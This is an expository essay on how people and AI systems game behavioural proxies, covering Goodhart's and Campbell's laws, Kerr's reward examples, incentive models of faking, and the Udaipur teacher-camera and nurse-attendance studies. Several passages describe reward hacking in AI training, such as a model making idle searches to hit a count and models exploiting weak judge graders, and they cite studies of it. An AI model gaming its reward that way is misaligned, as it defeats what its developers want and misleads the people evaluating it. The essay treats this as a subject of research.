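# Gaming measured behaviour: how people and AI systems satisfy proxies for effort and engagement without the activity

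## What a behavioural proxy measures and what it means to game it

A behavioural proxy is a measurable behaviour, or an instrument reading, that someone takes as evidence of an activity they cannot easily observe. Employers count keystrokes and hours of attendance because they want work. Schools log minutes spent in a course because they want learning, and developers of AI systems sometimes reward long written reasoning because they want careful reasoning. The activity they want, whether work, learning or careful reasoning, is the target activity. Gaming a proxy means raising it without doing the target activity.

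Rewarders mostly use proxies because they have little choice. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) examine the problem in economics, neuroscience and ecology. They argue that a rewarder can rarely observe a goal such as good education directly, cannot foresee every circumstance in which a measure will mislead, and often needs a single scale for ranking people. Their term, proxy failure, is broader than gaming because it covers any divergence between measure and goal.

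### From activity to reward

A typical reward of this kind has five parts: the target activity, a behaviour that usually accompanies it, a sensor or counter that registers the behaviour, a threshold on the count, and the reward itself. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Kerr (1995) described an insurance company whose merit rises had all five. The company wanted its health claims staff to do their jobs well, and it tracked their attendance by counting absences and late arrivals. Employees who reached three within six months lost their whole next merit rise, normally 4 or 5 percent, while those who stayed below three kept all of it. This is a threshold reward, which people receive either in full or not at all, depending on which side of a set level they fall.

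Every link in this chain could break. The link from activity to behaviour breaks when an employee comes in on time and does very little. Kerr says the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and attendance is what it got. The link from behaviour to counter was weak because the company counted occasions rather than days, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. An employee on a second absence who worried that a third would reach the threshold could stay away until the first was more than six months old, so a rule against absence gave some people a reason to prolong it. The reward also barely depended on performance, since outstanding work earned 5 percent, ordinary work 4, and gross negligence 3. Employees with twenty years' service also drew 90 percent of their salary, tax-free, while off sick. Kerr gives all this as an illustration, with no figure for how many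 employees took advantage.

### Simulated signals and empty compliance

John and colleagues open with a case from colonial Hanoi that separates two ways of gaming. In 1902 French officials, afraid of plague, offered a bounty for dead rats, and later one cent for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city.

A simulated signal is a reading that someone produces without the behaviour it should record. A tail from a living rat is one, because the tail should show that someone killed the rat. A weight left on a computer key is another, because the counter registers typing when nobody is typing.

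Some residents went further and bred rats for the bounty. A breeder who killed the rats before cutting off their tails would have been practising empty compliance instead. The measured behaviour, killing rats, takes place, but the activity it should indicate does not, because the sewers hold as many rats as before. An AI system that sends search queries only because they are counted does much the same.

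The distinction matters in practice because a better sensor helps with only one of the two. Hanoi's officials first paid for whole corpses, which prevented people from collecting a bounty on a rat and leaving it alive, but they stopped when the heaps became a nuisance. No inspection of a corpse, however thorough, would have shown that the rat had been farmed.

Whether a case is empty compliance or a simulated signal depends on how the rewarder describes the behaviour. Someone who types nonsense by hand has produced real keystrokes, so this is empty compliance if the measured behaviour is pressing keys, and a simulated signal if it is writing text. Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between tampering with the mechanism that issues a reward and getting an undeserved reward without tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes that distinction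 as somewhat imprecise.

### Errors, missed work and moved effort

A proxy can give a misleading reading even when no one is gaming it. John and colleagues draw a small causal diagram in which some actions raise only the proxy, some serve only the goal, and some do both. Whoever sets the reward ties it to the proxy, hoping for more of the actions that do both. But the incentive favours actions that raise only the proxy, which often seem to be easier.

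Honest work that the sensor misses is the opposite of gaming, because it serves the goal without changing the proxy. A keystroke counter records no activity while a clerk reads a difficult file on paper, and Kerr's college basketball player who passes to teammates has poor scoring statistics. A rewarder who treats every low reading as idleness will punish these people and give them a reason to start faking.

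Sensors can also be wrong without anyone gaming them. If a step counter counts a bumpy bus ride as steps, that is a measurement error, unless the passenger took the bus to gain steps. Such errors can raise or lower a reading, and there is no particular reason to expect more of them as the reward grows. Gaming shifts readings in the rewarded direction, and we would expect it to increase with the reward.

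The case hardest to distinguish from faking is when people move real effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. In Kerr's example, society hopes university professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. A professor who neglects students to write papers has still done real research. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models this shift of effort and classifies it as reward hacking, the machine-learning term for obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. That use of the term is defensible because the rewarder does lose something. But since the measured work is real, the natural remedy is to evaluate more of the job. Adding measures helps much less when people can fake each of them.

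### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

The general problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart commented that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

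In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart later described his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The law can hold without cheating, since banks and borrowers may simply adjust to a new policy. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's version, from a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) warn that wide reuse may have made the term ambiguous, and add that Campbell's law arguably came first.

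That law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who presented a version of his paper in Hungary in 1974. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) made two claims about any quantitative social indicator. The more people use it to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His police example shows both effects. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid outside contractors based on pupils' gains on achievement tests, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that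 it was mostly anecdotal.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* uses the names of both Goodhart and Campbell. In its "Goodhart regime", effort shifts while the evaluation stays fixed. In its "Campbell regime", a capable agent weakens the evaluation itself by producing outputs that are harder to assess. The paper's account of the Campbell regime is a conjecture.

In a 1975 article, Kerr blamed whoever sets the rewards. People find out what earns a reward and do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often to the near exclusion of everything else. He argued that managers who complain about their staff should therefore look at what they reward. He traced misplaced rewards to a fascination with objective criteria, an overemphasis on highly visible behaviour, a concern for morality or fairness over efficiency, and hypocrisy, by which he meant that some rewarders are getting what they want.

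Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that looks foolish for one goal may be sensible for the other. This objection matters for any charge of gaming, because the charge assumes that someone has correctly identified the target activity.

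### Paying for a proxy and inferring from it

A proxy can set someone's pay or only inform an opinion. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) makes the same distinction between measuring a system and motivating behaviour. An effort signal is a proxy that someone uses to infer whether a person or an AI system tried, even if no reward depends on it.

Campbell noted that people trusted Chicago's census figures and suspected its voting figures, even though elaborate precautions surrounded the voting and very few surrounded the census. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census, so hardly anyone had a reason to corrupt it. Similarly, he thought achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching but lose their value once the score becomes the goal.

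In John and colleagues' theory, a proxy comes under pressure only when feedback based on it has consequences for those it measures and there are ways to improve it that partly bypass the goal. Even then, the proxy does not always fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues hand-designed imperfect rewards for a range of simulated environments. Optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

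Rewards can still come to depend on an effort signal without anyone announcing it. A manager who looks at an activity dashboard only "to get an impression", and later decides whom to promote, has attached a reward to the dashboard. Employees who merely suspect this have a reason to game it.

### Gaming without intent

People can also game a proxy without meaning to. Kerr's insurance company also tried to measure accuracy, by counting complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned an informal rule for doubtful claims: "When in doubt, pay it out!" A recruit who was only copying colleagues would have improved the accuracy figures without being more accurate or trying to manipulate them.

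For AI systems, the usual route is reinforcement learning, training that makes rewarded outputs or actions more frequent. A language model writes several answers to a task, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program runs correctly, while a process reward depends on the steps along the way, such as whether the model consulted a source before answering. When a mechanical check is not adequate, developers often use a judge model, a language model whose grades of another model's output serve as the reward.

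An invented example shows how gaming can emerge from this. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever it makes at least five searches. In 95 percent of attempts, the model searches only as needed, and 60 percent of those attempts happen to reach five. In the other 5 percent, it repeats idle queries and always reaches five. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each habit by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. Real training is more complicated, but under these assumptions idle querying accounts for about 53 percent of attempts after six rounds and 90 percent after ten. This happens without any plan to deceive, as long as the model occasionally makes idle queries at the start.

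*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, puts the general point in symbols. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be how well output $y$ to prompt $x$ does what developers want, and let $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ be the only score used in training, which comes from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Early in training, high-scoring outputs are usually good. Later, the model may produce unusual outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features, so that $\tilde{r}$ keeps rising while $r^*$ falls.

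Nobody observes $r^*$, so researchers have to look for the gap with a second, better measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge model supplied the training reward by marking answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judge models from different developers then marked the same answers against the same criteria, and the reference mark required all three to agree. If the training judge awards a gain that the panel does not, that is a sign that the model has exploited the weaker judge. The panel is also a proxy, though a better one. In medicine and science, it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

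*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the literature as treating the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. In the training environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), however, visible hacking appeared only once direct probing also gave a measurable sign that the model was anticipating what its evaluator would accept or reject. The pattern held in more than one model family. This is a single environment, and predicting a grader's response is not the same as intending to cheat, but the result suggests that gaming a proxy may still involve knowledge of the grader even when it requires no intent.

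Evaluators would do well to record whether a model gamed a metric separately from whether it considered doing so. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does this in its grading procedure. Each task states the metric that will decide the model's grade, and that metric is exploitable. A judge model decides from the final answer alone whether the model exploited it. The judge separately records whether the model, in its written reasoning, never considered the exploit, considered and rejected it, or considered and adopted it. An answer can therefore count as gaming even if the written reasoning never mentions the exploit, and a model that considers the exploit but does the work properly is not counted as gaming.

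## When faking the signal costs less than doing the work

Anyone offered a reward for reaching a measured threshold can do the work, fake the measurement or forgo the reward. A simple model of these options shows how likely detection has to be before faking is no longer worthwhile, and why a higher threshold can make the problem worse.

### One activity and one threshold

Suppose an employer pays a bonus $w$ to everyone whose counter shows at least $T$ hours of activity. Each hour of real work takes effort and time that an employee values at $r$. Faking costs a fixed amount $k$, perhaps the price of a gadget, plus $f$ for each hour faked. The employer catches a faker with probability $p$, and the faker then loses $L$, which includes the bonus and any further penalty.

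An employee who works ends up with $w - rT$. One who fakes can expect $w - k - fT - pL$. Since $w$ appears in both, faking beats working when

$$k + fT + pL < rT.$$

Faking also has to beat doing nothing, so the left-hand side must be less than $w$ too. Putting the two together, faking is the best option whenever $p$ is below

$$p^* = \frac{\min(rT,\, w) - k - fT}{L}.$$

Suppose an employer pays a bonus of 100 for 6 hours of keyboard activity, and real work costs the worker 10 an hour. Working then costs 60 and leaves 40. Faking the activity with a weight on a key costs 1 in total, but a worker who is caught loses 590, the bonus plus a penalty of 490. If the chance of being caught is $p$, faking costs $1 + 590p$ on average, which is less than 60 as long as $p$ is below 10 percent. At 5 percent, faking leaves 69.50 on average.

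Suppose a second employee's work costs them 20 an hour. Six hours would cost 120, so they would never work for a bonus of 100. Faking still beats doing nothing unless $p$ exceeds about 16.8 percent, so an employer who catches 12 percent of fakers deters the first employee but not the second.

The model assumes that people care only about their average gain. Someone who hates lying or fears disgrace faces a higher cost, which we can add to $k$ or $L$. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) combines these costs with fines and technical expenses into a single cost of falsification.

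### Higher thresholds, larger bonuses and cheaper tools

Each row below changes the first example only as described, except that $L$ also rises to 640 when the bonus is 150, because a caught faker always forfeits the whole bonus.

| Change | Best honest option | Faking pays while $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Work and gain 40 | 10.0% |
| Threshold of 8 hours | Work and gain 20 | 13.4% |
| Threshold of 12 hours | Give up the bonus | 16.8% |
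| Work costs 20 an hour | Give up the bonus | 16.8% |
| Bonus of 150 | Work and gain 90 | 9.2% |
| Bonus of 150, work costs 20 an hour | Work and gain 30 | 18.6% |
| Bonus of 150, work costs 30 an hour | Give up the bonus | 23.3% |
| Faking costs 9 an hour | Work and gain 40 | 0.8% |

A higher threshold requires more effort from honest employees, but putting a weight on a key takes the same effort for eight hours as for six. Once the threshold passes 10 hours, honest employees in the first example stop trying for the bonus and only fakers still collect it. Raising the threshold makes faking less attractive relative to work only if an hour of faking takes more effort than an hour of work.

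Larger bonuses make people who would have worked anyway slightly easier to deter from faking, because they have more to lose. A bonus of 150 also makes honest work worthwhile for the colleague whose costs are 20 an hour, but the employer has to catch 18.6 percent of fakers to make that colleague choose work over faking. People with even higher costs have more reason to fake than they did with a smaller bonus.

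Cheaper tools for faking matter most when they reduce the cost per hour. Someone who fakes work by sitting at the desk and pressing keys gives up nearly as much time as someone who works, so a detection rate under 1 percent is enough to deter faking. A device that presses the keys raises the rate needed to 10 percent. Its purchase price deters little, because a device that costs 40 adds only 1 to the cost of each bonus if its owner uses it to earn forty bonuses. A better device may also lower $p$ if its output looks more like typing.

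### Why readings pile up at the line

People lose the whole bonus if they fall slightly short of the threshold and earn nothing extra for working an hour past it. So we should expect readings to pile up at the threshold, or just above it if people leave a margin for error. This is called bunching, and it can happen without any faking.

Suppose that without a bonus 100 employees would work between 0 and 10 hours, spread evenly, and that each additional hour would cost them 40. If faking is impossible, a bonus of 100 for reaching 6 hours is worth up to two and a half extra hours of work. The 25 people who would have stopped between 3.5 and 6 hours therefore work exactly 6, leaving nobody in between.

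If these people can also fake, at the costs in the first example and with a 10 percent chance of detection, faking costs them 60 on average. Extra work costs less than that only for the 15 people within an hour and a half of the line. They finish honestly, and the other 45 below the line fake. If the fakers set their counters to 6, the pile at 6 grows to 60 people.

Readings pile up at the threshold in both cases, so the pile shows only that people responded to it. How far the gap extends below the threshold is more informative. Someone who would otherwise have worked 1 hour would need 5 more, at a cost of 200, to earn the bonus of 100. If people like that start to record 6 hours, honest effort is an unlikely explanation. To conclude this, an investigator needs to know what real work costs and roughly what the readings would have been without the bonus, perhaps from an earlier period.

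A more direct test is to measure the target activity independently. If comparable employees produce no more when their counters show 6 hours than when they show 4, that suggests the extra 2 hours don't reflect real work. If output rises with the readings, the work is probably real.

Recorded hours can cluster at one value for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as a six-hour shift or a counter that rounds to the nearest hour. Those clusters should stay put when the employer moves the threshold for the reward. If a cluster moves with the threshold, people are responding to the reward, but they could still be doing the work honestly and stopping when they have done enough.

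A smooth spread of readings does not prove that they are genuine. When faking extra hours takes no effort, a careful faker can record 6.4 hours one day and 7.1 the next.

### Designing a reward around falsification

One remedy is to reduce what someone can gain from a small lie. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a contract between two parties sharing a risk. One is indifferent to risk and has a fixed endowment. The other dislikes risk and has a random endowment, which is public but can be falsified by its owner at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, the paper describes the best contract that gives no reason to falsify. The payment is constant across the lowest endowments, then rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of endowment.

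A threshold reward puts the whole payment at one point. If an employer pays 100 once a worker records six hours, a worker with 5.5 recorded hours gains 100 by padding the record by half an hour. If the employer paid the same 100 in equal parts over the six hours, that padding would gain about 8.30. Spreading the payment protects against small exaggerations, but someone who can fake hours without effort could still fake all six.

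Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract overall may require some falsification, although none at the highest endowments. They gave simple conditions under which it requires none, but did not work out what the best contract looks like when it does involve falsification.

Perez-Richet and Skreta model a related problem, in which a decision-maker uses a test to approve or reject someone. Each person has a fixed true quality on a single scale, wants approval regardless of that quality, and can secretly falsify it. The designer commits to a test in advance, and the decision-maker wants to approve only people whose true quality meets a standard. Falsifying costs more the further the false quality is from the true one. They also assume that one large upward falsification costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it, and that people below the standard find it harder to pose as the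 very best than as the very worst.

The best test in this model sets the pass mark above the real standard and lets qualified people cheat their way up to it. Suppose a bonus of 100 should go to people who really worked at least 6 hours, and each hour of padding costs 50. If the pass mark were 6, everyone who worked more than 4 hours would find it worthwhile to claim the bonus, so the employer sets it at 8. Someone who worked 7 hours pays 50 to reach it, and someone who worked 6 pays 100 and breaks even. Someone who worked 5 would have to pay 150, so they don't try. The bonus goes to the right people, even though those who worked between 6 and 8 hours cheated to get it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. It would produce a large cluster of readings at 8, all from people who met the real standard.

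This seems to contradict the earlier model, where raising the threshold encouraged faking, because the two differ in whether how hard it is to fake the signal depends on the work actually done. Putting a weight on a key is equally easy for someone who worked five hours and someone who worked none, so no pass mark can separate them. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsification is free, no test gives the decision-maker useful information. Their model also deals with sorting people rather than motivating them, because nobody in it can respond to a higher pass mark by doing more real work.

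If results are easy but not effortless to falsify, even the best test makes mistakes. One illustration spreads people's true quality evenly from −3 to 2, sets the real standard at 0, and compares three levels of difficulty in falsifying a result. At the highest level, the test makes no mistakes. At the middle level, every qualified person passes, but the formula also gives people just below the standard about a 13 percent chance of passing, because without that chance they would cheat to guarantee a pass. At the lowest level, qualified people pass only 80 percent of the time.

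Qualified people also bear the expense of cheating. In the hours example, someone who worked exactly 6 hours spends 100 to win 100. Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) raised this objection in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, and added that such cheating might encourage more. They therefore looked for the best test that gives nobody a reason to falsify.

If real working times are spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours, this test replaces the pass mark with a chance of a bonus that rises steadily from zero at 5 hours to certainty at 7. Each extra recorded hour in that range adds 50 to the expected bonus, exactly what it costs to fake, so padding gains nothing. Employees as a group do better, but the employer does worse because some people who worked 5.5 hours get the bonus and some who worked 6.5 don't. The method depends on small lies costing something. If the cost of padding grows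 with the square of its size, small exaggerations cost almost nothing, and the best test of this kind is uninformative.

### What audits and penalties cost honest people

Audits deter faking by raising $p$, and penalties deter it by raising $L$. In the first example, doubling $L$ to 1,180 halves the detection rate needed, to 5 percent, so rare audits with severe penalties seem like an inexpensive deterrent.

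The bargain is worse once audits also catch honest people. Let $q$ be the probability that the employer wrongly punishes someone who did the work, with the same loss $L$. Faking now beats working when

$$k + fT + (p - q)L < rT,$$

so only the difference between the two probabilities deters. If $q$ is 2 percent, $p$ has to reach 12 percent, and the honest employee's expected gain falls from 40 to 28.20. Doubling the penalty would let the employer manage with a detection rate of 7 percent, but honest employees' expected loss from false accusations would double, from 11.80 to 23.60. With the original penalty, honest work stops paying altogether once $q$ reaches about 6.8 percent.

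False accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees find real work so burdensome that they fake it despite a 12 percent chance of being caught. The employer catches 6 of them and, with a 2 percent false positive rate, punishes 19 of the 950 honest employees.

Better enforcement can also help honest people, however. In the example with the pass mark of 8, if the employer raises the cost of padding from 50 to 100 an hour, the pass mark can come down to 7. Out of 100 people spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours, 10 now pad instead of 20, and together they spend 500 instead of 1,000. But at intermediate costs, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that making falsification more expensive lowers test takers' average payoff, because it reduces the chance of approval for those below the standard.

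Employers may also struggle to keep auditing. If audits deter all faking, they catch nobody, so an employer who pays for each audit is tempted to stop, and faking becomes worthwhile again. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who cannot commit to future decisions and who, at each moment, hires a worker, fires them or continues a costly probation with a new test. A bad worker sees the test and can spend effort imitating a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. The employer either reaches the right decision after a costly delay or decides at once and risks getting it wrong. An employer who could commit in advance would keep the test the same throughout probation, even when nearly certain whether the worker was good or bad.

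Detection can also work without fines. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a decision-maker who sees how much a person has falsified and discounts the result to match. The test needs more possible results than pass and fail, so that a result can lose value gradually as falsification increases. In their model, when falsification is free, a test gives useful information only if the decision-maker discounts in this way. In the simplest case, with two levels of quality, they show that the best such test gives the decision-maker at least half the benefit of knowing the truth.

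### Keeping the rule secret

An employer can also avoid telling people exactly what counts. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that if civil service candidates do not know which part of a subject the examiners will test, they have to study all of it.

Ederer and colleagues model an employee with two tasks, where only the employee knows which one takes less effort. The employer wants a balance of both and pays in proportion to noisy measures of performance on each. An employee who knows the pay rates is tempted to do only the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of proportional pay schemes with disclosed rates can get both employees who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks.

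Their alternative is a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate, after the employee has done the work. An employee who dislikes risk will hedge by doing some of each. In the version where the other task earns nothing, the gap between the two efforts is

$$\frac{\ln \lambda}{a\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times more effort the harder task takes, $\beta$ is the winning rate and $a$ measures the employee's aversion to risk. The formula holds as long as the employee does some of both. With $\lambda = 1.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $a = 4$, the employee puts 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. If $a$ falls to 0.5, hedging is no longer worthwhile and the employee does only the easier task.

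In this model, secrecy beats openness only if the employee knows something the employer does not, the employee is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer's desire for balance outweighs the employee's preference between tasks. Otherwise, some open scheme is better. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, with no aversion to risk, so a coin toss would not by itself make an AI system hedge.

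Ederer and colleagues compare only schemes in which pay is proportional to performance once any random draw has been made. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated open scheme could do better, though employees might not understand it. Randomness also does not always help. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that it has no value in its model of a test that people can manipulate.

Uncertain pay makes a job worse for anyone who dislikes risk, including employees who would never have gamed an open rule. In the model, the employer has to raise fixed pay to keep them. Employees who cannot easily leave might have to accept the risk without the higher fixed pay.

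The coin toss shifts real work between tasks, but secrecy may do much less against faked readings. Suppose the employer in the first example replaces the 6-hour threshold with a secret one, equally likely to be 4 or 8 hours. Honest employees do best by working 8 hours to be safe, which leaves them 20 instead of 40. A faker leaves the weight on the key for longer. The employer now has to catch 13.4 percent of fakers instead of 10, the same as with an announced threshold of 8 hours.

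Hiding which reading counts can be more effective. Suppose real work automatically produces five different readings and the employer secretly uses one of them. To be sure of the bonus, a faker has to fake all five. If each costs 12 to fake, the total is 60, the same as the cost of the work, and faking gains nothing even if the employer never catches anyone. But if each costs 1, the faker spends only 5, and the detection rate needed to deter faking falls only from 10 percent to about 9.3 percent.

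## Monitored work: attendance, keystrokes and AI usage counts

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, has taken part in two experiments on getting staff to turn up for work, the first with village teachers and the second with government nurses. Both schemes sharply raised attendance at first. About half of the teachers' gain remained four years later, but the nurses' gain had disappeared in under a year and a half.

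### Teachers paid by photograph

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied single-teacher schools, which closed whenever the teacher was absent. In September 2003, Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil had to photograph the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera recorded the date and time, and tape and a seal protected the buttons that set its clock. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers in 56 comparison schools continued to receive a flat wage of 1,000 rupees a month, then about 23 dollars, and were reminded that they could lose their jobs for repeated absence.

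A teacher with a camera and $d$ counted days in a month earned, in rupees,

$$500 + 50\max(0,\, d-10).$$

A teacher earned 500 rupees for ten days, the old wage of 1,000 for twenty, and 1,300 for a full month of 26. Holidays and training days counted automatically. Pay did not jump at the formula's ten-day threshold, so one false day gained a teacher at most 50 rupees.

A separate research team visited every school unannounced once a month, and teachers understood that these visits did not affect their pay. Over 30 months, the visitors found teachers absent 21 percent of the time in the camera schools and 42 percent in the comparison schools. Duflo and colleagues put absence before the programme at 44 percent, but they also report attendance of 66 and 64 percent in the two groups at that point, which implies absence of about 35 percent. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between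 the groups.

The visits also give a rough idea of how much gaming took place. On 1,337 days, the team had both a visit and camera data for the same school, and the two matched 80 percent of the time. On 88 of those days, the visitor found the school closed although the photographs were valid. Some of these mismatches had innocent explanations, such as a visit after school had ended. On the remaining 54 days, or 4 percent of the 1,337, the teacher was away when the visitor came but appeared in both photographs. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a visitor sees only one moment of the day.

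The opposite mismatch was about three times as common. On 13 percent of the days, the school was open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. Some of these teachers presumably cut the day short, but others may have taught the full six hours and taken the first photograph late.

A teacher could also have stayed all day and taught nothing, so the visitors noted whether children were sitting in the classroom, whether the blackboard had writing on it and whether the teacher was talking to the children. These are crude signs of teaching, but a teacher had no time to arrange them before the visitor walked in. When schools were open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as teachers without them, so their pupils received more days of teaching. After a year, test scores in the camera schools were 0.17 standard deviations higher. After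 two and a half years, pupils there were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a formal primary school, which requires passing a test.

The pay formula offers a way to check whether the money made a difference or teachers came in only because they felt watched. A teacher who has been ill and has only 5 counted days, with 5 left in the month, can reach at most 10, which still pays 500 rupees. The teacher therefore has no financial reason to come in until the next month begins, though the camera still records absences. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance jumped at the start of the new month among teachers in this position, but not among those who had already passed ten days.

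We would expect that pattern if money mattered. Fear of dismissal could also produce it, if teachers thought Seva Mandir would fire them for working fewer than ten days in a single month. But the charity dismissed nobody during the study, and its head of education said it judged teachers over a year or more.

Duflo and colleagues also used the daily records to estimate the effect of other pay rules. They calculated that Seva Mandir could have obtained the same average attendance, 17 days a month, by raising the cutoff to 21 days and the bonus to 75 rupees a day. This would have saved 193 rupees per teacher per month, or 22 percent. However, teachers in their model can only attend or stay away, not fake attendance, and the cheaper rule would have raised the reward for each false day beyond the cutoff from 50 rupees to 75.

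Seva Mandir kept the cameras after the evaluation ended. When researchers monitored the schools again for a year from September 2006, attendance was 72 percent in the camera schools and 61 percent in the others.

### Nurses and their time stamps

Absence was at least as bad among the district's government nurses. A 2003 survey found that village health posts were closed 56 percent of the time, and the nurse was on duty elsewhere nearby in only 12 percent of those cases. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the attempt by Seva Mandir and the government to repeat the teachers' success with the nurses.

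At each monitored post, Seva Mandir fixed a register to the wall and supplied a password-protected machine that stamped the date and time. The nurse had to stamp and sign the register at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. At 33 randomly chosen posts with one nurse, the monitoring covered Mondays, when the district had ordered all nurses to be at their posts. At 16 posts with two nurses, it covered three days a week for the second nurse, who had a yearly contract. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each recorded absence, and to be suspended after a second such month.

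Researchers again made unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59 percent of monitored days at the monitored one-nurse posts and 30 percent at the comparison posts. The comparison figure rests on few visits because researchers did not visit those posts until September. From November to the following June, both figures were 43 percent. By July 2007, monitored nurses were at their posts on about a quarter of Mondays, less often than unmonitored nurses. The contract nurses' attendance also fell, from over 60 percent of monitored days to about 30 percent.

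The official records for the contract nurses explain much of this. In February 2006, they were present for the full day on about half of the monitored days and absent without an excuse on almost 20 percent. Another 17 percent were recorded as exempt and 3 percent as machine faults. Over the following months, full days at work became rarer, but recorded absences did not increase. Exemptions and machine faults made up the difference, and the administration penalised very few nurses.

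A nurse with a faulty machine did not have to stamp the register until she had a working one. Seva Mandir's staff could give her one only if they found her at her post, so she could avoid monitoring by staying away. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall, and nurses told Seva Mandir that they would do this. From September 2007, nurses had to take broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days.

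Exempt days were for official work away from the post, such as meetings, surveys and immunisation, and they counted as attendance. The nurse's supervisors at a larger health centre were supposed to verify them. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not increased. The growth in exempt days came from reported fieldwork, which nobody could check. Excuses that the district had earlier ruled out also reappeared. Because the health centres would not share their lists, we cannot tell whether supervisors granted these exemptions or nurses invented them and supervisors let them pass.

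A few exemptions could remove the whole penalty, because it applied only to nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days. An imaginary nurse who comes in on 4 of 12 monitored days has missed 8, so she loses pay for 8 days. If her supervisor accepts 2 of those absences as fieldwork, she has missed exactly half and loses nothing. She avoids the penalty by having absences reclassified, without faking a stamp or sitting idle at the post.

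In the first months, attendance on unmonitored days at one-nurse posts was 23 percentage points higher in the monitored group than in the comparison group, so the nurses were not making up for monitored days by skipping others.

But patients gained little even while the nurses were coming in. Visitors found fewer than one patient on average at an open post, with no significant difference between monitored and comparison posts. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on the public service, needed more time to notice the improvement or not wanted the care on offer. The nurses did attend, so this was not gaming, but they could only treat patients who came.

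### Why the cameras lasted longer

The schemes differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. Better equipment seems a weak explanation, since both devices resisted tampering and both schemes excused people whose device broke down. The rule for teachers was more generous on paper, because a teacher who reported a broken camera within 48 hours received credit for the missing day. Job security doesn't seem to explain much either. The regular nurses had tenure and the teachers did not, but attendance also collapsed among the nurses on yearly contracts.

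A more likely explanation is who applied the rules. Seva Mandir ran the schools, collected the film and paid the teachers. J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India* suggests that government schools would not have allowed this control. With the nurses, Seva Mandir only recorded attendance. The health administration decided which absences counted and whether to deduct pay, and it was also the body the nurses could pressure. The head of the district had wanted the scheme, so cancelling it would have been embarrassing. Banerjee and colleagues think health officials found it easier to leave the rules in place and make sure they no longer affected anyone.

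J-PAL, a research network that includes the nurse study's three authors, concludes in *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. That seems too strong for a job like nursing, where a rule without discretion would have punished a nurse for vaccinating children in the next village. Teachers in these schools worked in one room, so Seva Mandir rarely had to ask whether they might legitimately have been elsewhere.

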